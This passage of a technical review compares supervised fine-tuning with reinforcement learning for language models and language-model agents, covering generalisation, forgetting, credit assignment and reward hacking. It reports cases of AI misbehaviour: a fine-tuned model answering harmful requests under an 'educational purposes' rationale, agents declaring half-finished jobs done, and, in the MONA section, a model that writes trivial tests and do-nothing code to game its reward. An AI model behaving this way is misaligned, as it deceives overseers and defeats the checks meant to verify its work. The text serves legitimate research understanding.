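Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that Chu and colleagues' examples did not include long reasoning, and that other comparisons stopped SFT early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long solutions to mathematics problems, written by a larger model and checked for correct answers. Scores in other subjects fell at first, then recovered, and most ended above the base model's.

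The table shows how much the schedule and the examples mattered. Training for a single pass used smaller batches, so it included as many updates as training for eight passes.

| SFT data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long mathematics solutions, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
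| Long mathematics solutions, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Final summaries of the same solutions | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The arithmetic game, Countdown, resembles Chu and colleagues' card task. Training on long Countdown solutions improved the model's programming and science, so SFT on a narrow task can teach something general. Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. Weaker base models gained little or got worse from the same kind of data, and tended to copy only the length of the solutions. Very aggressive training eventually lowered scores in mathematics and other subjects. Training on the long solutions also weakened the model's safety training,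 and it more often answered harmful requests after reasoning, for example, that the answer was for educational purposes.

These results show that SFT can generalise, but not that it can match reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can by giving both methods similar amounts of data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but not on the general tests. That comparison was uneven, because reinforcement learning had used eight solutions per problem.

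Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT dataset. When it contained as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the general tests. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers let SFT match it, perhaps because many of their steps were still correct. SFT on the same total number of solutions, with 90% from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model, did better than reinforcement learning itself.

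The best dataset therefore depended on reinforcement learning having already happened, much as the ChessBench network's labels depended on Stockfish's search.

Some of the original gap may also reflect the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that usually has ten options, the base model scored 9.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. The model trained by SFT on one solution per problem from the stronger model scored only 1.1%, far below random guessing, probably because the marking program couldn't parse many of the SFT model's answers.

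Reinforcement learning doesn't always generalise well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics and programming. Qwen3-14B-Base got worse in fewer areas after SFT, and on graduate-level science questions it scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning. The SFT lasted only one and a half passes through the data, so Ren and colleagues' results suggest that longer training might have reduced some of these declines.

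### Does staying close to the original model prevent forgetting?

One explanation for these differences is that reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning solutions the model wrote itself, so it mostly adjusts behaviour the model already has. SFT may push the model towards text it would hardly ever write. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ.

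Suppose a base model solves a question with algebra 30% of the time and with a systematic search 10% of the time, and guesses wrongly the other 60%. All the policies below solve the question every time, but some are much further from the base model than others.

| New policy | Algebra | Search | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct methods in their original proportions | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
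| Algebra only | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Search only | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) proves that keeping the correct answers in their original proportions always gives the smallest divergence. SFT on an expert who always searches would give the result in the last row.

They tested the explanation by changing the training data while keeping the SFT objective the same. Their program starts with an expert's solution and repeatedly proposes rewrites. It rejects rewrites that lose the correct answer and tends to accept those that the base model would be more likely to write. Models trained with SFT on the rewritten solutions often learned new tasks better and forgot less than models trained with strong on-policy methods. On a chemistry task, they also learned better and forgot less than models trained with SFT on the original solutions. Since only the data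 had changed, this is good evidence that unfamiliar solutions cause much of SFT's forgetting.

"4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may always write "four". SFT trains a model to copy this preference, while a reward for correctness is the same for all three. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple classifier with several ways to express each of two answers. SFT raises the score of the teacher's preferred expression on inputs typical of the new task. On some inputs, this expression can then score highest even when the other answer is correct. They prove that this can cause errors on an earlier task the classifier had mastered, even though every demonstration was correct. Reinforcement learning causes no such errors under the same conditions, which include an initial policy with no preference among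 styles.

KL divergence doesn't fully explain forgetting, however. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than SFT, even though it led to a larger KL divergence. They also examined attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. Of the heads that mattered for the task in the original model, about 68% still mattered after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT. The experiment covered only one model, and reinforcement learning started from the SFT version, so it tested reinforcement learning after SFT rather than in place of it.

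Shi and colleagues also found that SFT quickly added many specialised features, or patterns of activity inside the network, while reinforcement learning made fewer changes. They identified a small set of features that were more active when a model trained by reinforcement learning solved problems the base model had failed. Switching these features off made the trained model worse on a range of tasks, and strengthening them made the base model better.

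### Is the advantage that checking is easier than solving?

Swamy and colleagues (2025) link the benefit of reinforcement learning to tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one. In the card game, four numbers can be arranged with three operations and brackets in 7,680 ways, but checking a proposed answer takes only three calculations. A simple checker can therefore provide a useful reward even when nobody has written a solution to copy.

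Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning generalised better when the checker could respond to more of the model's attempts at each problem. With one check, accuracy under the new card values rose by 0.48 percentage points, and with ten it rose by 5.99. But more checks also gave the model more chances to revise its answer, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the checking and how much from the extra attempts.

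The same checker can select solutions for SFT, as it did for Ren and colleagues. Being able to check solutions easily therefore explains where useful training data can come from, but not why reinforcement learning should use that data better than filtered SFT does. Hou and colleagues' result is especially hard to explain this way, because SFT generalised better after they added solutions that had failed the check.

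### Reinforcing several methods

Cheng and colleagues propose another explanation. In their theoretical model, reinforcement learning strengthens every method that solves the training questions, whereas SFT strengthens only the method in each demonstration. In the earlier example, a model trained with reinforcement learning ends up using algebra 75% of the time and search 25% of the time. If only algebra can solve a similar new question, that model succeeds 75% of the time, while a model that learned only to search always fails.

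This result requires a small penalty for moving away from the base model. Without one, the method that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. The model can also lose variety when the training questions favour one method. If algebra works on all of them and search works on only half, the model ends up using algebra even on a new question that needs search, so reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too.

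Hou and colleagues' experiments support the idea that variety matters. They used another language model to label the methods in their training solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Larger SFT datasets covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often on the general tests and solved more questions with them. This could be one reason SFT needed so many solutions to match reinforcement learning.

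In practice, reinforcement learning doesn't preserve all this variety. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 solutions from the Qwen base model with 16 from its trained version on each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used a single method all 16 times.

### New abilities or more frequent successes?

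Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may make the model more reliable on problems it previously solved only rarely. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after training it solves them 90% and 0% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 10.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would almost certainly solve only the first. Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, which suggests that training had mainly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely. Liu and colleagues (2025), in the ProRL project, reported that prolonged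 training could instead increase the range of problems a model solves.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes. Most often, Pass@1 rose and Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But Pass@1024 rose on BoxNet, a planning task that the base models rarely solved. After training on mathematics, Qwen's Pass@1 on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On one set of programming problems, whether Pass@1024 rose or fell depended on whether the models were trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics with code.

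Pass@1024 can increase without the model learning a new method, because training can make the model use a method more often that it already used on rare occasions. If training raises the chance of a correct solution from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of finding one within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%.

Allowing many attempts can also make a base model look better than it is when answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A trained model may therefore have a low Pass@1024 partly because it guesses less.

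The solutions themselves give more direct but still incomplete evidence. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that did not appear among the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. For one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions all 16 times, whereas the trained model used a faster binary search 11 times. But 16 solutions are a small sample, and a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them.

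The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning is more likely to make a model's rare successes more frequent than to invent methods from nothing. This distinction matters less to a user who can make only a few attempts, because a method that appears once in 10,000 attempts is hardly available to them. It matters more for what further training can achieve, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce if none of the model's solutions to a question is correct. The take-or-invest learner has a similar problem if it never invests.

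### Choosing a starting point

SFT can help with problems the model can't yet solve, because an expert's solution still provides a training signal. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites earlier work in which relatively small models learned to reason better from a stronger model's solutions than from reinforcement learning. This is why developers often use SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

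The model that scores best after SFT isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of SFT on logic puzzles, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. For one small model, the form of SFT that scored highest before reinforcement learning scored lowest after it.

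Zhang and colleagues attribute this to compounding error. If an expert's first step helps only when followed by steps the model rarely takes, copying that first step leaves the model in a position it can't use.

The remedy resembles the importance weighting in YouTube's recommender. It weights each token by the model's probability of writing the rest of the solution, divided by the data source's probability of doing so. If the source would write a particular continuation 72% of the time and the model 1% of the time, the token before it gets a weight of about 0.014. The largest improvement on the logic puzzles was for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which solved 38.3% of them when reinforcement learning followed the weighted SFT, compared with 13.1% when it followed ordinary SFT on the same data.

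## Language-model agents: one result after many actions

A language-model agent acts through software. It may edit files and run commands to repair a program, as the coding tools Codex and Claude Code do, or search a website for a product and buy it. After each action the software returns something new, such as an error message or a web page, which the model reads before choosing the next action. So an attempt can't be treated as one large decision, the way a written solution to a mathematics problem can.

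The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair project in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists typical failures on long tasks: the model loses track of an earlier decision, drifts from its goal or declares a half-finished job done.

### What an outcome reward adds to copying

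Developers can train an agent by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recorded sessions. The SFT loss penalises declaring the job done too early as a few wrong tokens, no more than a harmless difference in the wording of a command. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the agent once, at the end, based on what its actions led to. This favours habits that finish more jobs correctly, such as running the tests before stopping. The agent also practises in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

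*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household with tasks such as heating an apple and putting it on a table. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 43% of the tasks after SFT on ideal sessions, and 72.8% after training with GRPO, which compares the results of several attempts at the same task. Ideal sessions contain few mistakes to recover from, so compounding error could explain much of the gap, but the comparison didn't test this.

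### How much information a result carries

A recorded session provides a label for every token the agent wrote. An outcome reward provides one result per attempt. If the agent succeeds with probability p, that result carries on average

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, but only about 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because nearly every result is the failure that anyone would have predicted. At that success rate, a group of 8 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, of containing any success. Outcome-only group training learns nothing from the other 92%. It takes an average of 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to get one with a success in it. At 64 turns each, that is about 6,600 turns.

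Success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a task consists of several subtasks, the agent completes each with probability 0.8, and one failure spoils the result:

| Subtasks | Chance of success | Information per attempt | Groups of 8 with any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.91 bits | 96% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.49 bits | 60% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.09 bits | 9% |
| 40 | 0.013% | 0.002 bits | 0.1% |

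If the program also recorded how many of the 20 subtasks the agent completed before its first failure, each attempt would provide about 3.6 bits of information instead of 0.09.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for the policy gradient in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. They measure its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average gradient relative to its random variation. With n subtasks and a probability p of completing each, the ratio under an outcome reward shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of the ratio, so at p = 0.8, going from 10 subtasks to 20 requires about 9 times as many attempts. If the reward is the fraction of subtasks completed, the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, under some further conditions. Giving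 each turn credit for its own progress improves the ratio further, and when the subtasks are independent, the ratio can even increase with n.

Copying recorded sessions avoids this drawback, but the number of bits in a training signal doesn't measure how useful it is. Many labels in a recorded session are for wording that doesn't affect the result, and one rare success can reveal a strategy that no recording contains.

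### One score for every action

Suppose an agent has to heat an apple and put it on the table. It finds the apple, opens an empty drawer, heats the apple, then leaves it in the sink and stops. Two of the eight attempts in its group succeeded, so GRPO gives every action in this failed attempt the same advantage, −0.58. The last column shows the credit each action would get if we knew the chance of eventual success after each action.

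| Action | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Credit under GRPO | Change in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the apple | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.58 | +0.15 |
| Opens an empty drawer | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.58 | −0.05 |
| Heats the apple | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.58 | +0.35 |
| Leaves it in the sink and stops | 0.70 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.70 |

GRPO makes all four actions less likely, including the two that helped. As in AlphaGo's policy training, such errors average out only over many attempts. Wang and colleagues trained the small model with GRPO and looked at actions that the agent took in identical states in different attempts. The share of these actions that received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another peaked at more than 40%. Between 39% and 47% of attempts made some progress but failed, and GRPO gave them the same reward as attempts that achieved nothing.

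### Learned critics

One remedy is a critic, a value network like the one PPO already has. The change in the critic's estimates then determines the credit for each action, as in the last column of the table, so the method works only if those estimates are good enough to distinguish one action from another.

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested this on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They stopped an agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, and completed the task several times from each one to estimate its true value. They checked how often PPO's critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as these estimates. The critic was less accurate further from the end of the task, and its accuracy on the earliest decisions was close to chance.

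A critic can predict results fairly well overall and still fail this test if its errors are larger than the differences between the actions. TD-Gammon's errors mostly cancelled between similar positions, but Liu and colleagues' result suggests that the errors of a critic for language-model agents don't reliably cancel when the end of the task is far away.

Their method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability of eventual success, and adds credit for changes in this prediction to PPO's usual advantage. The weight of the added credit depends on how reliable the prediction has been in the current batch:

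weight = (1 − squared error / squared error of a constant guess) × share of variance explained

Each factor is limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a quarter of the attempts succeed. Always predicting 25% gives an average squared error of 0.1875. An unbiased critic that halves this error scores 0.5 on both factors, so the weight is 0.25. If the critic does no better than the constant guess, the weight is 0 and training falls back on PPO's own estimate. SCALE improved on the other reinforcement learning methods by up to 4.1 percentage points, and did better than them in most of the tests. The tests covered five sets of tasks and three models.

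### Milestones

Another remedy is to reward recognisable progress, which shortens the wait between an action and its feedback, much as subgoals did for the simulated robots. In the method of Wang and colleagues, called BEACON, a program detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as picking up an object or heating it. Training then works as follows:

1. The program cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones.
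2. Every action in a completed segment earns a reward, which shrinks by a factor of 0.95 for each step between the action and the milestone.
3. The program compares this reward with the average reward per action in that segment, among all the attempts that reached the same milestone.
4. It adds the difference to the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage.

Suppose a milestone is worth 10 points and two attempts pick up the apple, one after 3 actions and one after 10. The quick attempt's actions earn 9.0, 9.5 and 10 points, and the average across the two attempts is 8.8 per action. Compared with that average, the action that picks up the apple gets about +1.2. If the quick attempt later fails, its GRPO advantage of −0.58 lowers the action's total to about +0.7, so the action still becomes more likely. The slow attempt's first action earns only 6.3 points, so it gets −2.5 from the same comparison.

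The next table gives success rates in ALFWorld by task length. If the agent makes no mistakes, a short task takes at most four actions, a medium one five to seven, and a long one more than seven. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same state across different attempts.

| Model and training | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 76.7% | 73.9% | 53.5% |
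| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.7% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, BEACON | 96.8% | 87.0% | 92.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 84.1% | 79.7% | 64.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 93.6% | 91.8% | 79.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, BEACON | 95.1% | 94.9% | 90.0% |

BEACON's lead over GRPO on the larger model grows from 11 points on short tasks to 15 on medium and 25 on long ones. On the smaller model, it falls from 20 points on short tasks to 13 on medium ones, then rises to 39 on long ones. Length may not be the only cause. For the smaller model, the long-task figures for PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are identical to Liu and colleagues' figures for a single type of task, in which the agent must find and place two objects. Something else about handling two objects could therefore account for part of GRPO's decline.

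The milestones have to be meaningful. With BEACON, the smaller model's overall success rate was 91.4%. It fell to 82.8% when half of the real milestones were missing, and to 74.2% when the milestones were five random points in each attempt, barely above GRPO's 72.8%.

An agent can also learn to reach milestones without completing the task. When Wang and colleagues removed the score for the whole attempt and kept only the comparisons within segments, success in ALFWorld dropped to 23.4%. In WebShop, success fell much less, from 75.6% to 67.9%, probably because each page the agent reaches usually brings it closer to the right purchase.

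Fu and colleagues prevent this problem with a different scoring rule. They take the milestones from a reference solution, and an agent that reaches the goal by another route gets full credit for any milestones it skipped. No set of intermediate milestones can then earn more than finishing. The choice of milestones determines how closely the agent must follow the reference solution. If every token is a milestone, the agent has to reproduce the solution almost exactly, as in SFT. If the final answer is the only milestone, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Between these extremes, the agent is rewarded for reaching particular intermediate results but can choose how to reach them.

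### Credit for each action

Some tasks have no obvious milestones, but if a simulator can return to an earlier state, the program can estimate an action's effect by trying what happens next. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, do this with a method called FACTOR:

1. The agent completes an attempt.
2. The program restores the environment at two points in the attempt, usually one in each half, and lets the agent continue four times from each.
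3. A critic learns to predict the average results of these continuations.
4. Each action gets credit equal to the change in the critic's prediction, plus any reward received at that step.
5. The program divides this credit among the action's tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that look most responsible once the environment's response is known.

The credits always add up to the advantage of the whole attempt. In the apple example, they sum to −0.25, the final result of 0 minus the starting estimate of 0.25. An inaccurate critic can assign credit to the wrong action but can't change the total. The credits had the same sign as independent estimates from further continuations 77% of the time early in training and 89% later.

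FACTOR builds on SERL, which gives every action the same overall score but adjusts it from token to token. The following results compare the two in ALFWorld, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Actions in the attempt | Share of test games | SERL | FACTOR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 18% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 0.4 |
| 6 to 10 | 34% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 1.4 |
| 11 to 20 | 31% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 3.4 |
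| 21 or more | 17% | 82.6% | 88.2% | 5.6 |

The trend matches the theory, but the evidence for it is weak. The figures come from one training run and 134 games. The last row covers about 23 of those games, so its gain of 5.6 points is little more than one extra success. The number of actions also depends on how well the agent plays, so the rows don't separate long tasks from attempts that went badly.

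Results from three training runs are more reliable. FACTOR beat SERL by 2.2 points in ALFWorld, 2.4 in WebShop and 4.2 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments whose tasks are the longest of the three. Replacing the separate credits with equal ones lowered FACTOR's scores by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points, respectively. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL but only 25% more time, because the extra continuations are short and run in parallel. SERL still scored lower when given the same amount of computing time as FACTOR.

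The method requires an environment that can be returned to an earlier state. A program can restore a simulated kitchen or a copy of some files, but it can't unsend an email. Reloading the earlier text into the model isn't enough, because the text may omit something about the environment that affects the result.

Zhang proves that we sometimes can't even tell from a log of text, actions and results whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent restarts a server exactly when the server has a hidden fault, which is half the time, and every attempt succeeds. Perhaps the attempts with the fault would have failed without a restart, and restarting would have been harmless in the others. Or perhaps the attempts with the fault would have succeeded anyway, and restarting would have made the others fail. The log is the same in both cases, but always restarting would succeed every time in the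 first and only half the time in the second.

All of these comparisons used fairly small models, mostly with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and most took place in text games, simulated shops and similar test environments. A larger model may start with a higher success rate, in which case an outcome reward carries more information and better credit assignment helps less. Real work also has fewer clear milestones and fewer states that a program can restore.

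### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

A conversation is also a sequence of actions, because each reply affects what the user writes next. Suppose someone asks for an article about optimism and doesn't say who will read it. A judge who sees only the next reply will probably prefer a finished draft to a question about the readers. But the draft may be wrong for those readers and need several rounds of correction.

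*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to take these later turns into account. A second language model plays the user and is given the user's goal. For each possible reply, the two models continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score combines how well a conversation achieves the user's goal with a judge model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. Suppose drafting first leads to a quality of 0.7 and a length penalty of 0.3, while asking a question first leads to a quality of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1. The question then gets a reward of 0.7 and the draft gets 0.4, even though the question contains no part of the article.

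In tests on document writing, programming and mathematics, task performance was on average 18.5% higher than the baselines', and judge models rated the interaction 46.3% better. The second figure is weaker evidence, because a similar rating was part of the reward. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. This is better evidence that the model had learned something useful to real users, not only simulated ones. However, rewards computed over the next few turns don't cover everything a user may care about, such as whether they learned to write the next article themselves.

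### Do trained agents transfer to new environments?

An agent trained in one environment may have learned general skills or only habits that work there. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, and tested every model in all five. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine; in TextCraft, it makes items from recipes in a game; and in BabyAI, it carries out instructions in a grid world. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's gains over the untrained model in percentage points.

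| Training environment | Gain in the same environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 |

Training improved both models' performance by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training. In unfamiliar environments, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one.

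Transfer was best where the environments required similar skills. The larger model gained 18 points in WebShop after training on SearchQA because it had learned to search for the important details rather than paste in the whole request. Training on BabyAI reduced the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues found that BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and that the agent had come to depend on the list. A reward for the final result can't discourage this dependence as long as the agent keeps succeeding with it.

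Within one environment, the agents generalised much better. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in several environments, in turn or mixed together, also worked well. A model trained first in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than one trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell by only 0.2 points. Developers can therefore broaden an agent's abilities by adding environments, but these results give little reason to expect much improvement in environments where it hasn't trained. The study didn't include agents trained on recorded sessions, so it doesn't show whether copying transfers better or worse.

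### How much of a recorded session to copy

SFT did badly on Wang and colleagues' household tasks, but its results depend on what the recordings contain and how much of them the model sees. Dang, Just and Jia studied the second factor in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (October 2026). They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,000 sessions in which a stronger model completed tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They cut off the sessions after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, and tested each trained model eight times on every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that agents have to solve with real commands.

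| Part of each session copied | Training hours | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least 6 times in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 tokens | 10 | 78 | 24 | 4 |
| First 8,000 | 22 | 97 | 25 | 8 |
| First 12,000 | 35 | 111 | 29 | 9 |
| First 16,000 | 51 | 110 | 26 | 9 |
| 8,000, then selected half to 16,000 | 39 | 122 | 28 | 11 |
| 8,000, then selected three quarters to 16,000 | – | 126 | 26 | 14 |

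Models trained on the shortest extracts tended to stop too early. Longer extracts included more examples of the stronger model diagnosing and fixing errors, and the number of successful attempts in which the trained model recovered from an error rose from 61 with 4,000-token extracts to 83 with 16,000-token extracts. Like the robots that learned to retry, the models learned this without a reward. However, the model trained on 16,000-token extracts also tended to work longer than necessary. Its successful recoveries took an average of 15.1 rounds of commands, compared with 12.6 for the model trained on 12,000-token extracts.

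Dang and colleagues explain the levelling-off as a trade-off. Cutting sessions short leaves out what happens later, but later situations vary more between sessions, so they are harder to learn from the same number of recordings. They therefore train first on the opening 8,000 tokens of every session. They then continue training on longer extracts, using only the sessions whose next part the partly trained model already assigns a fairly high probability. These continuations are closer to what the model can do itself, and the same idea was behind weighting tokens before reinforcement learning on logic puzzles.

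The order of training may account for some of the improvement. When Dang and colleagues instead continued with the least likely half of the long sessions, the model still succeeded in 120 attempts, compared with 122 for the most likely half. In the other comparisons, the model succeeded in 2 to 17 more attempts with the more likely sessions.

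## Flawed rewards: when looking further ahead makes behaviour worse

Go and chess programs were rewarded for winning, which is what their designers wanted. Most rewards match the designers' wishes less closely. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want, and a longer horizon gives a learner more ways to do it. The simulated recommender that shifted its users' preferences was one example.

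Flattering a user to get a good rating takes a single action, but exploiting a blocked sensor takes at least two, one to block the sensor and another to collect a reward that the sensor would have prevented. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) calls the second case multi-step reward hacking, meaning that the high return requires at least two steps.

A learner with a discount factor of 0 gains nothing by blocking the sensor. With a larger discount factor, the later reward adds to the value of blocking it, as it did for "invest". Longer strategies are harder to check because there are more of them. With four possible actions at each step, there are four one-step strategies but about a million ten-step ones. Early steps can also undermine the evaluation of later ones.

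*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble when designers want one reward but train on another. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the return they train on and lowers the one they want. If the learner can choose from all policies, including random ones, every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant. With a finite set of policies, useful pairs that are not hackable always exist. Designers can therefore try to limit the strategies that training finds, as well as improve the reward.

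### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner that steered a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. The aim was to finish the race quickly, but the learner earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the track. It went in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for blocks had changed which policy was optimal.

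Suppose a boat near the finish can end the race for 5 points or circle forever at 1 point per step. With a discount factor of g, circling has a return of 1/(1 − g), which is 3.3 when g is 0.7 and 10 when g is 0.9. The boat therefore finishes the race if its horizon is shorter than five steps and circles if it is longer. A short horizon wouldn't help a boat far from the finish, which would chase the nearest block anyway.

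DeepMind notes that intermediate rewards are safe if they are potential-based. Such a reward depends on changes in a score assigned to each state, such as the distance left to the finish. Without discounting, the boat gets no net reward for a full circle, because it ends where it started. The reward for reducing walking distance in the indoor navigation experiment worked in much the same way.

### Replacing future rewards with approval

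MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the whole return that follows, while MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how much it will help later:

MONA credit = r₀ + approval₀

The overseer can be a person, a program or another model, but it must judge each action without seeing what the action led to. The training code records a whole attempt, splits it into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward and applies an ordinary policy gradient. This makes each step similar to a contextual bandit problem, although the agent's actions still determine which states it reaches.

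Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes an agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. But the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, so MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step.

### Writing tests and then code

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, learned on 649 programming problems, with another 500 kept for evaluation. Each attempt had two steps:

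1. The model reads the problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of Gemini scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but its instructions don't ask how much of the problem they cover.
2. The model writes code to solve the problem. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The follow-up post *MONA Three Month Later* explains that the task stands for work such as research, where developers may have to rely on the agent to define a good result.

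Gemini could already solve such problems, so the experimenters told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it learned. Each method had ten training runs with the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward for the code.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods produced better code, but ordinary training already led to narrower tests. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. This program is eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which reduces its length penalty by 0.016.

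Ordinary training earned more of the measured reward. MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests that played no part in the reward.

The same scores can lead to opposite choices, as in this simplified example. Suppose the overseer scores strict tests at 0.9 and trivial ones at 0.1, and the code passes strict tests with probability 0.6 and trivial ones with probability 1.0.

| Tests | Overseer's score | Chance that the code passes | Ordinary credit for the tests | MONA credit for the tests |
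|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.69 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.01 | 0.1 |

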